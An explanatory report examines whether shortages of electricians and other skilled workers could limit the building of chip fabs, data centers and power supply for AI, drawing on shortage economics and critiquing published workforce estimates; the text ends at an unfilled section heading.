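# Skilled labor shortages as a constraint on building chip fabs, data centers and power plants for frontier AI

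## What has to be built for more AI compute, and who builds it?

The computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, called compute, depends on chip factories that cost around $20 billion each, data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city of a million people, and the power plants and lines that supply them. Electricians, pipefitters, welders, equipment installers, technicians and engineers build all of this and keep it running. Many people in the construction and chip industries say there are not enough of these workers. If they are right, and if higher pay cannot quickly bring in more, the shortage could slow the growth of AI however much companies are willing to spend.

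### From wafer to running model

Production begins in a fab, a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced processors for AI. These processors need very fast access to data, so chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come mostly from South Korea, right beside them. A separate plant joins the processor and memory into one module, a step called advanced packaging.

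Server makers mount these modules on boards, and the servers go into racks in a data center. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes the power and cooling systems that support the racks. A substation lowers the voltage of power from the grid and sends it to a central distribution unit. If the grid fails, batteries take over immediately, and diesel generators start if the outage lasts more than a few minutes. The computer hardware uses 70 to 90% of the electricity, and most of the rest goes to cooling, because chips turn nearly all their power into heat.

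The last link is the power supply, and it is often the slowest. A data center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build, while grid work takes 5 to 10 years, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a survey by power engineers at Aalborg University in Denmark. The wait from planning to connection ranges from about two and a half years in Dallas to seven in Virginia and ten in Tokyo. Some developers have finished a building and then had no power to run it, which is one reason some now build their own power plants next to their data centers.

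An AI chip earns nothing until it is running in a data center, so a delay in building fabs, data centers or power supply holds up the rest. TSMC therefore sends its own staff to check construction progress and power supply at American data centers before it commits to more fabs. They have been reassured so far, according to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%*, a Chinese-language transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call.

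### A fab, phase by phase

Yue, who runs subcontractor engagement at the construction company Skanska, divides the building of a fab into three phases: the core and shell, the fit-out, and tool installation. Site work comes before these and a long period of testing comes after.

Surveyors, heavy-equipment operators and laborers first grade the land and lay foundations and buried pipe. Ironworkers, crane operators, carpenters and concrete crews then put up and enclose the structure. This work is much the same as on other large industrial projects.

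During a fab's fit-out, electricians, pipefitters, plumbers, welders and sheet-metal workers install the systems that supply power, ultrapure water, gases and filtered air, and remove waste. Yue puts mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems at roughly a quarter of a fab's construction cost. Much of the work is in or around the cleanroom, where a little dust or a badly welded gas line can ruin wafers, so even a good pipefitter from an office tower has to learn contamination control.

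Tool installation comes next. Riggers move the chipmaking machines into place, field engineers from the manufacturers assemble and align them, and pipefitters and electricians connect each one to power, gas, water and exhaust. During commissioning, engineers test the systems together. Process engineers then run trial wafers, and the fab ramps up to volume production only once enough of the chips work.

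On TSMC's campus in Phoenix, Arizona, nearly every one of these phases is under way at once. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first fab was ramping up production, the third would start to receive equipment in September 2027, and the fourth was at site preparation. The company broke ground on a fifth phase on December 4 (EconoTimes, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion*, 2026). The second fab best shows how long the whole process takes. TSMC (2022) announced in December of that year that construction had started and that production would begin in 2026. By October 2026, according to 张, the building was complete and crews were installing tools, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027. Close to five years will therefore separate the start of construction from the first volume output, including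 most of a year after the building is finished.

A new generation of chips takes even longer. TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. Part of that time goes to developing the process in the laboratory, which more electricians would not speed up.

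People in the industry disagree about how much skilled labor constrains the chip boom. Yue calls it the biggest constraint, ahead of capital and technology. But Skanska sells construction services, so its staff have some reason to stress how scarce good builders are. TSMC, which buys those services, told investors in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. But it was discussing its machine suppliers at the time, and companies have reasons to sound confident on earnings calls.

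### A data center, phase by phase

A data center is a simpler building than a fab, but it contains a lot of electrical equipment. Construction begins in the usual way, with crews clearing and grading the site, pouring the foundations, raising the frame and closing the roof. Construction Executive, the magazine of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, mentions hundreds of thousands of square feet of concrete slab and roofing on such projects, which is a lot of work for concrete crews and roofers.

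Large numbers of electricians then install switchgear, transformers, batteries and backup generators, and pull heavy cable through miles of conduit (the pipe that protects wiring), which they also install. The same magazine puts electrical work at roughly half of the "pad-ready scope". It doesn't define that term or explain the figure, and its publisher represents contractors, so the figure is best treated as an informed impression. A large electrical share is still plausible for a building meant to run computers. Pipefitters, plumbers, and heating and cooling mechanics work on the chillers, pumps and pipes at the same time, and their share of the work grows when AI chips need liquid cooling.

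Server fit-out is the data center's counterpart to tool installation in a fab. Technicians bolt in the racks, connect them to power and coolant, and lay the fiber-optic cables that let thousands of chips work on one model. Commissioning agents and controls engineers then test everything together, often by cutting the power to see whether the batteries and generators respond. The operator must also pass the grid company's connection tests, and Song and colleagues note that surprises at this stage can delay the opening.

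A different workforce builds the off-site power supply. Lineworkers string transmission lines, substation crews install transformers, and boilermakers, welders and millwrights assemble power plants.

### Three groups of workers

The "talent shortage" that news reports often describe in chips or data centers spans at least three labor markets. A surplus of workers in one does little to fill a gap in another.

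Workers in the construction trades build the facilities. They move from project to project, sometimes across the country, so the same electrician may work on a fab one year and a data center the next. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four to five years, though laborers and helpers can start within weeks.

A much smaller group installs and commissions the equipment. It includes the machine makers' field engineers, welders qualified for ultrapure gas lines, and the engineers who test a data center's power systems under load. Most of them first become journeymen, technicians or engineers, and then need months or years on the particular equipment. No single course teaches this work. Because the group is small and arrives near the end of a project, when the schedule has little slack, a few absences can cause disproportionate delays.

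The third group runs the facility for decades. Technicians maintain the machines, and engineers keep the process stable and improve it. A technician needs up to two years of college, and sometimes none. TSMC, for example, says its technician jobs in Arizona require no degree, and it offers free training for them. An engineer needs at least a four-year degree, and a process engineer usually needs some years in a working fab to become fully useful.

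The ratio of construction workers to permanent staff varies by type of facility, and published job figures make it hard to see. A large fab project can have around 10,000 workers on site in a day, according to Yue. The first three Arizona fabs will directly employ about 6,000 people, or some 2,000 each. The US government's summary from NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the chip subsidy program) lists more than 20,000 "accumulated construction jobs" for the same three fabs. That figure comes from the Greater Phoenix Economic Council, which works to attract investment to the region. It adds up jobs over years of building, so it is not the number of workers on site at any one time.

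Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) gives more than 40,000 construction jobs over the life of the enlarged project and more than 18,000 on-site employees once it is complete. Reading the 40,000 as a peak crew would badly overestimate how many electricians Phoenix needs in any one month. EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) gives more than 21,000 "post-construction positions" for the wider buildout, so the permanent figure is also uncertain by a few thousand.

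A data center needs far fewer people once it is open. When Meta announced its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024, it expected about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs. Meta has since enlarged the project, so both numbers are dated, but the ratio of ten builders to one permanent employee is very different from a fab campus's. A data center owner mainly has to find builders for two or three years, while a chipmaker also has to staff its plant with technicians and engineers for as long as it runs.

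### The size of the buildout in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' own guidance. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers of data center capacity were delivering late, which suggests that unfinished buildings are now delaying at least some of the spending.

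Most of this worldwide spending, however, buys chips and servers. US Census figures for data center buildings, which leave out the servers and racks, are smaller but more useful for questions about labor. Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, reported that this spending rose 73% in a year. Industry trackers give much larger totals for projects that have yet to start. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Drive Billions in U.S. Q4 Kickoffs* counted $160 billion of US data center projects due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, though some planned projects start late or never start.

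Data center capacity in gigawatts is harder to pin down, because trackers count different things. The property firm CBRE estimated that the main US markets had 10.9 GW of capacity in the first half of 2026, with construction at a record and only 1.4% of space vacant (Vincent, 2026). Song and colleagues list 11.3 GW in operation in Virginia alone, and another 37.5 GW planned there. These figures can both be right, since CBRE mainly tracks space that landlords rent out and leaves out much of what technology companies build for themselves.

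The Census figure of $85 billion a year allows a rough cross-check. Song and colleagues give construction costs of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt for Virginia, Atlanta and Dallas, so $85 billion would pay for 7 to 8.5 GW of new capacity a year. If each project takes 18 to 36 months, roughly 10 to 25 GW is under construction in the United States at any one time. The true figure would be lower if AI data centers cost more per megawatt than the average. The number of workers this implies depends on estimates of labor per megawatt, which vary about as widely as the capacity range.

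TSMC said in October that it had nearly 20 chip plants under construction worldwide, its fastest expansion ever. It plans 13 in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. These figures include advanced packaging plants as well as leading-edge fabs, and they leave out Samsung, Intel and the memory makers. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts TSMC's eventual total in Arizona at 12 fabs and packaging plants. Construction has not begun on most of them.

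Forecasters of AI progress follow these projects because more compute has been one of the main drivers of better models, and because widespread use of those models also requires data centers. Anyone who extends the recent growth of compute into the 2030s also assumes that fabs, data centers and power plants will open on time. In 2023, Pilz and Heim thought that even explosive demand for AI was unlikely to push the growth of the world's data center capacity above 40% a year, mainly because of limits on specialized parts, spare grid capacity and suitable sites. They listed skilled personnel among the minor bottlenecks.

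## When does a labor shortage stop construction instead of raising its cost?

In the textbook account, rising wages end a labor shortage. Suppose employers want 10,000 electricians at $40 an hour, but only 8,000 people will do the work for that. Some employers then offer $45. People move in from other jobs, some electricians work longer hours, and a few employers drop projects that are no longer profitable, until the number of electricians wanted equals the number available. In this account, a shortage raises the cost of construction and stops only the least valuable projects. Anyone who thinks missing workers could hold up AI data centers, which are worth a great deal, has to explain why this process would fail.

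### What people mean by a shortage

When economists debated the shortage of engineers in the 1950s, Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, noted that people used the word "shortage" in different senses. Some meant that the country had fewer engineers than it needed for a goal, such as fighting a major war. Any workforce is short in this sense if the goal is high enough, and many forecasts of how many electricians America "needs" for AI use the word this way. Others meant that employers wanted more engineers at the current salary than they could find. That gap closes once salaries rise, unless something holds them down, as wartime controls did.

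Blank and Stigler preferred a testable definition, in which a shortage exists when the supply of workers grows more slowly than the demand for them at recent salaries. Salaries then rise, and employers give some of the work to people with less training. Engineers fit this definition poorly. Their salaries fell by about a third relative to average earnings between 1929 and 1954. Their starting salaries jumped after the Korean War began, but new graduates in accounting and business got nearly the same raises.

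Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained how a shortage could last for years even in a free market. Demand keeps rising while wages are still catching up with earlier demand. Employers take time to notice that they can't hire at the old salary and more time to agree on a raise, and workers take time to hear about the better pay and move. They called this a "dynamic shortage". Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, lists the three causes Arrow and Capron identified: a rapid and persistent rise in demand, a supply that responds weakly to pay, and a market that reacts slowly.

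Arrow (1958) had already worked out the mathematics in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*. For one kind of worker, let X be the number of unfilled jobs. At any given wage, demand grows by *e* workers a month. Each extra dollar on the hourly wage reduces X by *m*, because some people join the trade and some employers cancel jobs. Employers raise the wage by *k* dollars a month for every unfilled job, so X changes by *e − mkX* a month. X rises from zero and levels off at *e/(mk)*, where it stays while the wage keeps rising by *e/m* dollars a month.

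In a made-up example, demand grows by 1,000 electricians a month, each extra dollar of pay narrows the shortage by 2,000 workers, and employers raise pay by five cents a month for every 1,000 unfilled jobs. The shortage settles at 10,000 workers, and pay then rises by 50 cents a month but stays $5 below the level that would clear the market. If employers react twice as fast, the shortage halves, but pay still rises by 50 cents a month. So steadily rising wages don't mean that a shortage is going away, and you can't tell the size of a shortage from how fast wages rise.

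AI construction fits the description fairly well, since spending on data centers is rising fast and new electricians take years to train.

### Workers at the old wage

Veneri notes that employers may complain of a shortage even when a qualified person fills the job. When labor is plentiful, they get used to hiring people with a particular level of training and experience. When the market tightens, they may have to pay more or accept someone less ideal, and they call this a shortage. They also have a reason to resist paying more, because a company that raises its offer to new hires may have to give all its current workers the same raise. The last worker hired then costs far more than one salary.

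An essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking goes further, arguing that the groups warning of a shortage of American scientists were in effect speaking for employers in a pay dispute. The "seller's market" they predicted in the 1980s never arrived, and unemployment among new PhDs in technical fields rose.

Data center contractors might be in a similar position. Electricians usually work for a subcontractor, and one that has bid a fixed price loses money by raising pay, even if the AI company at the top of the chain would cover the difference. A subcontractor that sincerely complains it can't find electricians may only be unable to find them at the wage in its bid. Construction is still delayed until someone renegotiates the contract, and that delay is the slow reaction that Arrow and Capron described.

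### A small cost that can set the finishing date

Whether a labor shortage delays a building depends far more on the critical path than on how much the workers cost. The critical path is the chain of tasks whose delay delays the whole project. Suppose the electricians at a data center could finish in month 20, but the main transformer arrives in month 26. The transformer then sets the finishing date, and hiring more electricians would not bring it forward. If the transformer arrives in month 14 instead, the electricians set the finishing date, and each week lost to a missing crew delays the project by a week. Waiting on the transformer is common. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the average wait for a large transformer in North America at more than two years.

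The cost of labor and the cost of delay can be far apart, as they are for a data center with 1 GW of computer hardware. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), assumes about 5 person-years of skilled work per megawatt, or 5,000 in all. Other estimates run to about twice that. *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (Fore, 2026) reports that union journeymen near Washington earn about $59.50 an hour, or roughly $120,000 a year before benefits. With overtime, or as foremen, they can make closer to $200,000. The labor bill would then range from about $0.6 billion (5,000 person-years at $120,000) to $2 billion (10,000 at $200,000). The top of that range is probably too high even with benefits included, because apprentices in the area start at about $26 an hour.

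On Epoch AI's figures, construction labor is about 2 to 5% of the total cost of a data center, so doubling construction workers' pay would add another 2 to 5%. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research organization tracks data centers by satellite, puts the total at $38 billion per gigawatt of computer hardware, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. Data centers with newer chips may cost more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a cost of up to $47 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

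Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, which scales to about $2 billion a month for 1 GW. Doubling every site worker's pay for the entire project would therefore cost no more than about the revenue lost to a one-month delay.

That comparison overstates the case for raising pay, though, because a delay mostly postpones a data center's revenue rather than eliminating it, and postpones some of its costs too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues account for this in their model, where a three-month delay reduces a 100 MW center's lifetime value by $178 million. That is about $1.8 billion at 1 GW, or $600 million a month. At that rate, doubling pay would have to bring the opening forward by one to three and a half months to be worthwhile. This is still a good deal for a developer whose project is held up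 by a lack of electricians, and a raise would rarely need to be that large.

The value of finishing a month sooner also depends on who wants the compute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its analysis to the industry, reports prices of up to $50 billion a year for a gigawatt available soon, or about $4 billion a month. At its own conservative rental rate, a gigawatt brings in only $1 billion a month. Delay costs most when the chips have already arrived. Epoch AI puts the annual cost of servers and networks at 24% of their purchase price, so leaving $26 billion of hardware idle wastes around $500 million a month. Developers normally avoid this by having the chips delivered last.

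### Who goes without

If AI developers can afford to double wages, they can outbid almost anyone else who wants to hire an electrician. The data center in the example earns about 5% of its construction and hardware cost each month. An apartment building typically earns well under 1% of its cost in monthly rent, so its owner has much less reason to pay a premium for speed.

Arrow's full model covers several kinds of worker who can partly replace one another. When demand rises for one kind, higher pay draws people from neighboring markets, which raises wages there even if demand hasn't grown. One inference from this theory is that a general shortage of electricians should first affect homes, offices and ordinary factories, whose builders would pay more, wait longer or cancel. Most American contractors could therefore accurately report trouble hiring in a survey even if every AI data center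 in the country opened on time.

### Where money stops helping

Outbidding other employers adds workers to AI projects only if those employers have people with the right skills. Many electricians wire offices and hospitals, and data center builders can hire them away. But hardly anyone outside the data center industry commissions the power system of a gigawatt data center. Suppose 1,000 people in the country can do this work and the projects under way need 1,300. Higher pay affects which projects get them, but it can't produce another 300 trained people within a year. Overtime would help, since moving from a 40-hour week to a 50-hour week gives 1,000 people the output of 1,250, at least until they tire. Past that point, AI builders are bidding against each other for a fixed pool of workers. A company that raises pay can speed up its own project only by slowing another's, so total compute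 grows no faster.

A lack of housing can also limit how many workers a site can hire, even at excellent wages. Richland Parish, where Meta planned for about 5,000 construction workers, has around 20,000 residents. A developer can rent every motel room in the area or build a camp, but building a camp takes months and requires construction workers too. According to Fore, Microsoft employs some electricians who commute from as far as 75 miles away and others who relocate temporarily.

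Employers who can't find the workers they want often lower the requirements for the job, but Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, point out that they can't do this in a licensed occupation. Many US states license electricians, and a license from one state is not always valid in another. CSIS recommends that states agree to recognize each other's licenses, which would let crews follow the work but would not increase the total number of workers nationally.

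None of these limits is absolute, but each makes the supply of workers respond less to pay over the year or two it takes to build a data center. In Arrow's model, this makes the shortage larger and the pay increases steeper.

### Why 45 to 70% is not labor's share

Electrical work makes up 45 to 70% of the cost of building a data center, according to the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main American electricians' union, which Fore cites. This widely quoted figure seems to contradict the example because it could easily be misread to mean that electricians' pay is about half the budget.

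But "electrical work" normally means everything in the electrical contract, including the equipment and cable that the electricians install and the contractor's overhead and profit. The percentage is also a share of construction cost, which excludes the chips. On Epoch AI's figures, electrical work is 45 to 70% of $12 billion, or $5.4 billion to $8.4 billion. CSIS assumes about 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, or 1.8 million hours for a gigawatt. At $100 an hour, which allows for benefits and some overtime, those hours cost $180 million, or 2 to 3% of the electrical work and 1.5% of construction.

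The CSIS estimate of hours could be too low. But even if electricians earning $200,000 a year worked all 5,000 to 10,000 person-years in the example, their pay would total $1 billion to $2 billion, or 8 to 17% of construction cost. The IBEW represents electricians and has an interest in showing how much depends on them, but its figure does support a claim about schedules. When half or more of a building's construction value is electrical equipment, electricians have to install and connect a lot of it before anything can run, so they are quite likely to be on the critical path.

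### How to tell whether labor is binding

Tests for a labor shortage usually start with pay. *Why is real wage growth anemic?*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions, describes the signs of a real skills shortage as few available workers combined with unusually strong wage growth. Veneri applied a similar test to 68 US occupations for 1992 to 1997, looking for fast growth in jobs and pay together with low unemployment. Seven occupations met the criteria, but other evidence pointed to a shortage in only one of them, special education teachers.

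The test can also miss real shortages. Veneri describes a 1960s study by Franke and Sobel of six skilled and technical occupations in Chicago and St. Louis, in which relative wages played only a minor part in easing shortages. Barnow and colleagues add that comparing wages across trades fails when the other trades are also short of workers, which seems likely when the same projects need electricians, pipefitters and welders. They look at whether employers add overtime, recruit from farther away, pay bonuses, train people themselves or turn down work. These actions are harder to fake than survey answers. Rapidly rising pay can show that labor is scarce, but not that the scarcity is delaying construction, because developers may be paying the higher wages and finishing on time.

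Idle equipment would be more direct evidence. If transformers and servers sit in a warehouse beside a site that has power but too few electricians, labor is the binding constraint there. If the site also lacks a grid connection, the idle equipment proves little. Labor can also be short where no equipment sits idle, because a developer who expects a delay can postpone deliveries.

Documented delays are useful evidence when they come with a stated cause, but companies rarely give one and often dispute the reports. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved some completion dates for OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028, partly for lack of labor, but Oracle said its projects were on schedule. Contractors also have an incentive to attribute delays to causes that their contracts excuse.

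Building times can help show whether labor is limiting construction without relying on anyone's explanation for delays. Epoch AI uses satellite images, company statements and official documents to estimate when a site first operates and when it passes 1 GW. If labor were the limit, projects of the same size should take longer as more of them compete for crews. The slowdown should be worst where sites cluster, and it should come after the roof goes on, when most of the electrical work happens. It should be easiest to detect at sites with their own power plants, which don't have to wait for the grid. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues analyzed Epoch AI's data in spring 2026, these sites averaged 13 months from start to first operation, compared with 25 months for sites that relied on the grid. If the 13-month average rose to 18 or 20, the grid queue could not explain the increase, though a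 turbine shortage could.

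## How many workers does a gigawatt of AI capacity take?

A gigawatt of data center capacity probably takes 5,000 to 9,000 person-years of on-site construction work, and the power plants that supply it take several thousand more. The evidence for these numbers is thin, but they are much lower than you would expect from many headlines about missing workers. This is mostly because the headline figures include other things, such as all the hiring the construction industry must do to replace retiring workers.

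### What the CSIS model adds up to

The 1 GW example used a labor rate from CSIS, whose model is one of the few with a published method. The model multiplies new capacity by 5 person-years per megawatt of data center, 6 per megawatt of power generation and 0.05 per megawatt of transmission. New capacity depends on how the AI boom develops, so CSIS estimates how many extra skilled workers the United States would need by 2030 in three scenarios. If investment peaks in 2025 and then falls, as it did after the dot-com boom, the country would need about 63,000. If AI spreads the way personal computers did in the 1980s, it would need a little over 100,000 workers. If AI becomes as fundamental as electricity, the country would build 50 GW by 2030 and need more than 140,000.

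The 140,000 does not follow from the rates in any obvious way. At those rates, 50 GW of data centers takes 250,000 person-years, the same amount of generation takes 300,000, and transmission adds 2,500, for a total of about 550,000 person-years, or 110,000 people working full time for five years. The 140,000 can't be the total number of person-years, because that much labor would build less than 13 GW. It might be the workforce in the busiest year. If construction speeds up as 2030 approaches, a buildout that averages 10 GW a year could well reach 12.7 GW in its last year, which would occupy 140,000 people. This is only a guess, because CSIS introduces its results as demand "in person-years" and then calls them workers, positions and jobs.

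It is also unclear which workers the 140,000 includes. The rates cover ten groups of occupations, including supervisors, engineers and office staff. But *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?*, a short summary by Smith, one of the model's two authors, describes the 140,000 as electricians, pipefitters, equipment operators, welders and laborers. If the other groups are additional, the busiest year must require even more workers. The average also depends on the starting date. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, the earlier model that this one refines, counts its totals from 2022. If the 50 GW is also counted from then, the work averages only 69,000 people a year, and some of the buildings are already open.

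CSIS first projected 80 GW, then cut it to 50 because AI chips in practice run at only about 60% of their capacity. That is a weak reason to expect less construction, because electricians have to wire a data center for the most power it might draw, even if some chips are idle part of the time. CSIS also argues that companies must buy 6 to 8% more chips for the same output with every ten-point drop in utilization, which raises costs and slows growth. If so, a fall from 90% to 60% would cut 80 GW to about 65, not 50. Building the full 80 GW would take about 880,000 person-years in the high case, or 177,000 people a year.

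On the other hand, many of the "extra" workers are already building data centers. Census spending figures suggest that American builders now add 7 to 8.5 GW of data center capacity a year. At 5 person-years per megawatt, that work employs 35,000 to 43,000 people. The high case, which averages 10 GW a year, would require only another 7,500 to 15,000 workers for data centers, plus those needed for power plants. CSIS made its estimate before much of the past year's 73% rise in spending, so builders have since done some of the hiring it called for.

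### Testing 5 person-years per megawatt

CSIS says it "set" the three rates, and its appendix doesn't trace them to payroll records from any project. CSIS does explain how it divided the hours among occupations. It assigns electricians about 1,800 hours per megawatt, which is 0.9 person-years, or 18% of the data center total. It gives 200 to 400 hours per megawatt for an ordinary office building and attributes the difference to denser server racks, backup power systems and complicated cooling.

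CSIS says it took its occupational shares for data centers from federal statistics on nonresidential building construction, but those statistics can't produce the 18% share for electricians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *NAICS 236200* table for May 2023 lists electricians in 13,140 of that industry's 858,220 jobs, or 1.5%. Applied to 5 person-years per megawatt, that share gives about 150 hours of electricians' work. CSIS must therefore have raised the electricians' share about twelvefold in a step it does not describe.

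The starting figure needed to be raised, because the firms in that industry are largely general contractors, which employ managers, carpenters and laborers and hire specialist firms to do the wiring. About 65% of electricians work for electrical contractors, according to *Electricians*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide to the trade. But if the starting figure was useless and the correction was a judgment, the true number could be 1,000 hours or several thousand. Electrical work accounts for a large share of construction cost, which suggests that 1,800 hours is more likely too low than too high, though much of that cost is equipment.

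A second, higher estimate comes from *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn't Power, It's People* (YazdanPanah, 2026), written for Chmura, a company that sells labor market software to developers. It estimates that a 64 MW data center takes 1.1 million hours of work over 20 months, or about 8.6 person-years per megawatt, with an average crew of 317 and a peak of about 750. The hours come from industry benchmarks for a 60 MW building, so this is also a planning estimate, not a measurement.

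The average crew of 317 works out to 5 workers per megawatt, the same as CSIS's rate, but those workers stay for 20 months, so the total is 8.6 person-years per megawatt. Reading "5 workers per megawatt" as 5 person-years underestimates the labor by about 40%. CSIS doesn't say where its 5 came from, so there is no evidence that it made this mistake.

YazdanPanah also cites a study that puts peak construction employment at 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt. At that rate, the same 64 MW building would need 45 to 130 people at its peak instead of 750. Even if 130 people stayed for the full 20 months, they would supply just 3.4 person-years per megawatt. Estimates that differ this much can't all describe the same kind of project, and the range shows how little data from actual job sites has been published.

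Reported crew sizes on the biggest campuses offer a rough check on these rates. If a 1 GW campus takes 30 months and its peak crew is 2.4 times its average, as in YazdanPanah's example, the crew would peak at about 4,700 people at CSIS's rate and about 8,100 at YazdanPanah's. *AI is great if you're an electrician* (Snow, 2026) gives a peak of up to 4,000 for the very largest projects, and Meta planned for about 5,000 in Louisiana. These numbers look closer to CSIS's rate but are also compatible with the higher one, because developers build a large campus one building after another, which keeps the crew steadier. For example, a site that peaks at 4,000 and averages 3,400 for 30 months uses 8,500 person-years.

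Whether a region can supply the workers depends more on the peak crew than on the average. YazdanPanah compared the 64 MW project, which has less than a tenth of the capacity of a gigawatt campus, with the workforce around a typical Midwestern site, using a rule of thumb that a builder wants 50 candidates for each opening. With an average crew of about 300, only structural ironworkers and insulation workers fell short. At the peak of 750, electricians, pipefitters, sheet-metal workers, millwrights and several other trades came under heavy pressure.

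### How many electricians there are

The United States had about 818,700 electricians in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The IEC, an association of mostly non-union electrical contractors, gives a figure of 749,545 for 2025 (IEC 2026). The difference is close to the number of self-employed electricians (about 8% of the trade), whom employer surveys leave out.

At the current pace of 7 to 8.5 GW a year, CSIS's estimate of 0.9 electrician person-years per megawatt implies that data center construction occupies 6,300 to 7,700 electricians, or just under 1% of the trade. A high estimate, which uses YazdanPanah's 8.6 person-years per megawatt and assumes that electricians do half the work, is 30,000 to 37,000, or around 4%. Even that is far less than most of the country's electricians, but it is a lot of people to find within a few years, particularly where several campuses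 are built near one another. One Texas builder told the Texas Tribune that an electrical subcontractor had lost two lead workers and several helpers to a data center.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year from 2024 to 2034, a figure often cited in this debate. Snow reported it in Quartz as a projected "shortage of around 81,000 electricians per year". The Fox Business op-ed *The country needs more electricity — and more electricians* presented a similar figure, 80,000, as the number of jobs open at the time.

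An opening in these projections is a job to be filled, not a missing worker, and employers fill most openings through ordinary hiring. The Bureau expects the number of electricians to grow by 77,400 over the decade, or fewer than 8,000 a year. The other 73,000 or so openings each year arise because electricians retire, change occupation or leave the workforce. Over ten years the openings add up to 810,000, almost as many as there are electricians now, so if they all went unfilled, few electricians would be left by 2034.

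### Half a million, 300,000 and 130,000

The Fox Business op-ed presents its larger number, the new electricians the country must train in the next decade, as a guess: "Our best guess? Probably half a million." The number rests partly on an assumption that 20,000 electricians retire each year. The Texas Tribune reports the same figure as a national trend, and Fortune (2026) gives it beside a projection that AI-driven demand will require more than 300,000 new electricians over a decade. In a single year, 300,000 electricians could wire about 330 GW of data centers at CSIS's rate, or about 70 GW at the high estimate, so the projection must either include a great deal besides data centers or count people who replace retirees.

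McKinsey, the consulting firm, estimates a need for 130,000 additional electricians, which is more credible but still large. It is 16% of the 2024 electrician workforce and well above the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects over ten years. At CSIS's rate, 130,000 electricians could wire about 144 GW in one year, and at the high estimate about 30 GW. McKinsey's figure depends on a goal for construction, so it is a "need" in the sense that Blank and Stigler distrusted. Goldman Sachs's estimate of about 510,000 new US jobs covers the growth of power supply for all uses.

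### How the contractors' forecast works

For construction as a whole, journalists most often quote figures from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association. ABC forecast that the industry would need 349,000 "net new" workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027 (Construction Executive, *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds*, 2026).

ABC begins with forecasts of construction spending. It assumes that every additional $1 billion of spending, adjusted for inflation, creates demand for about 3,450 workers, a ratio it derives from past spending and employment. It then factors in current job openings, unemployment in the industry and expected retirements. ABC keeps the full model private, so outsiders can't check how it combines these figures. The estimate covers all construction, including homes, roads and offices. ABC said that retirements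 would account for most of the demand in 2026, despite the AI boom.

The forecast also changes a lot from year to year, and it has fallen as AI spending has risen. Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026* reports that ABC forecast a need for more than half a million workers in each of 2023 and 2024, and 439,000 in 2025. On January 1, Construction Owners' *Construction Worker Shortage Looms Into 2026* (2026) was still reporting an earlier projection of about 499,000 for 2026, but two weeks later the projection fell to 349,000. It fell because the outlook for spending on other kinds of construction was weak and data centers are a small part of the industry, not because electricians had become easier to find.

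Press reports tend to omit these details. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, cited a Wall Street Journal article in reporting that construction was short roughly 439,000 workers in November 2025, most of them skilled. That number matches ABC's forecast of how many workers the industry would have to attract during all of 2025, which is different from the number of unfilled jobs in November. Ma (2026), in *The U.S. construction industry's need for labor is soaring*, mentioned that retirements drove most of the 2026 demand, but the headline linked "half a million new workers" to spending by AI giants. ABC also has an interest in large numbers, because it represents employers and used the same announcement to ask Congress for a new work visa system.

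ABC's ratio of 3,450 workers per $1 billion is far too high for a data center. At a construction cost of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, it comes to 35 to 41 person-years per megawatt, which is at least four times YazdanPanah's estimate and seven times CSIS's. The ratio includes office staff and everyone else on a construction payroll, but the gap is mainly because so much of a data center's cost goes to transformers, generators and chillers that a billion dollars buys far fewer hours of labor than it would for houses or schools.

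### OpenAI's 20%

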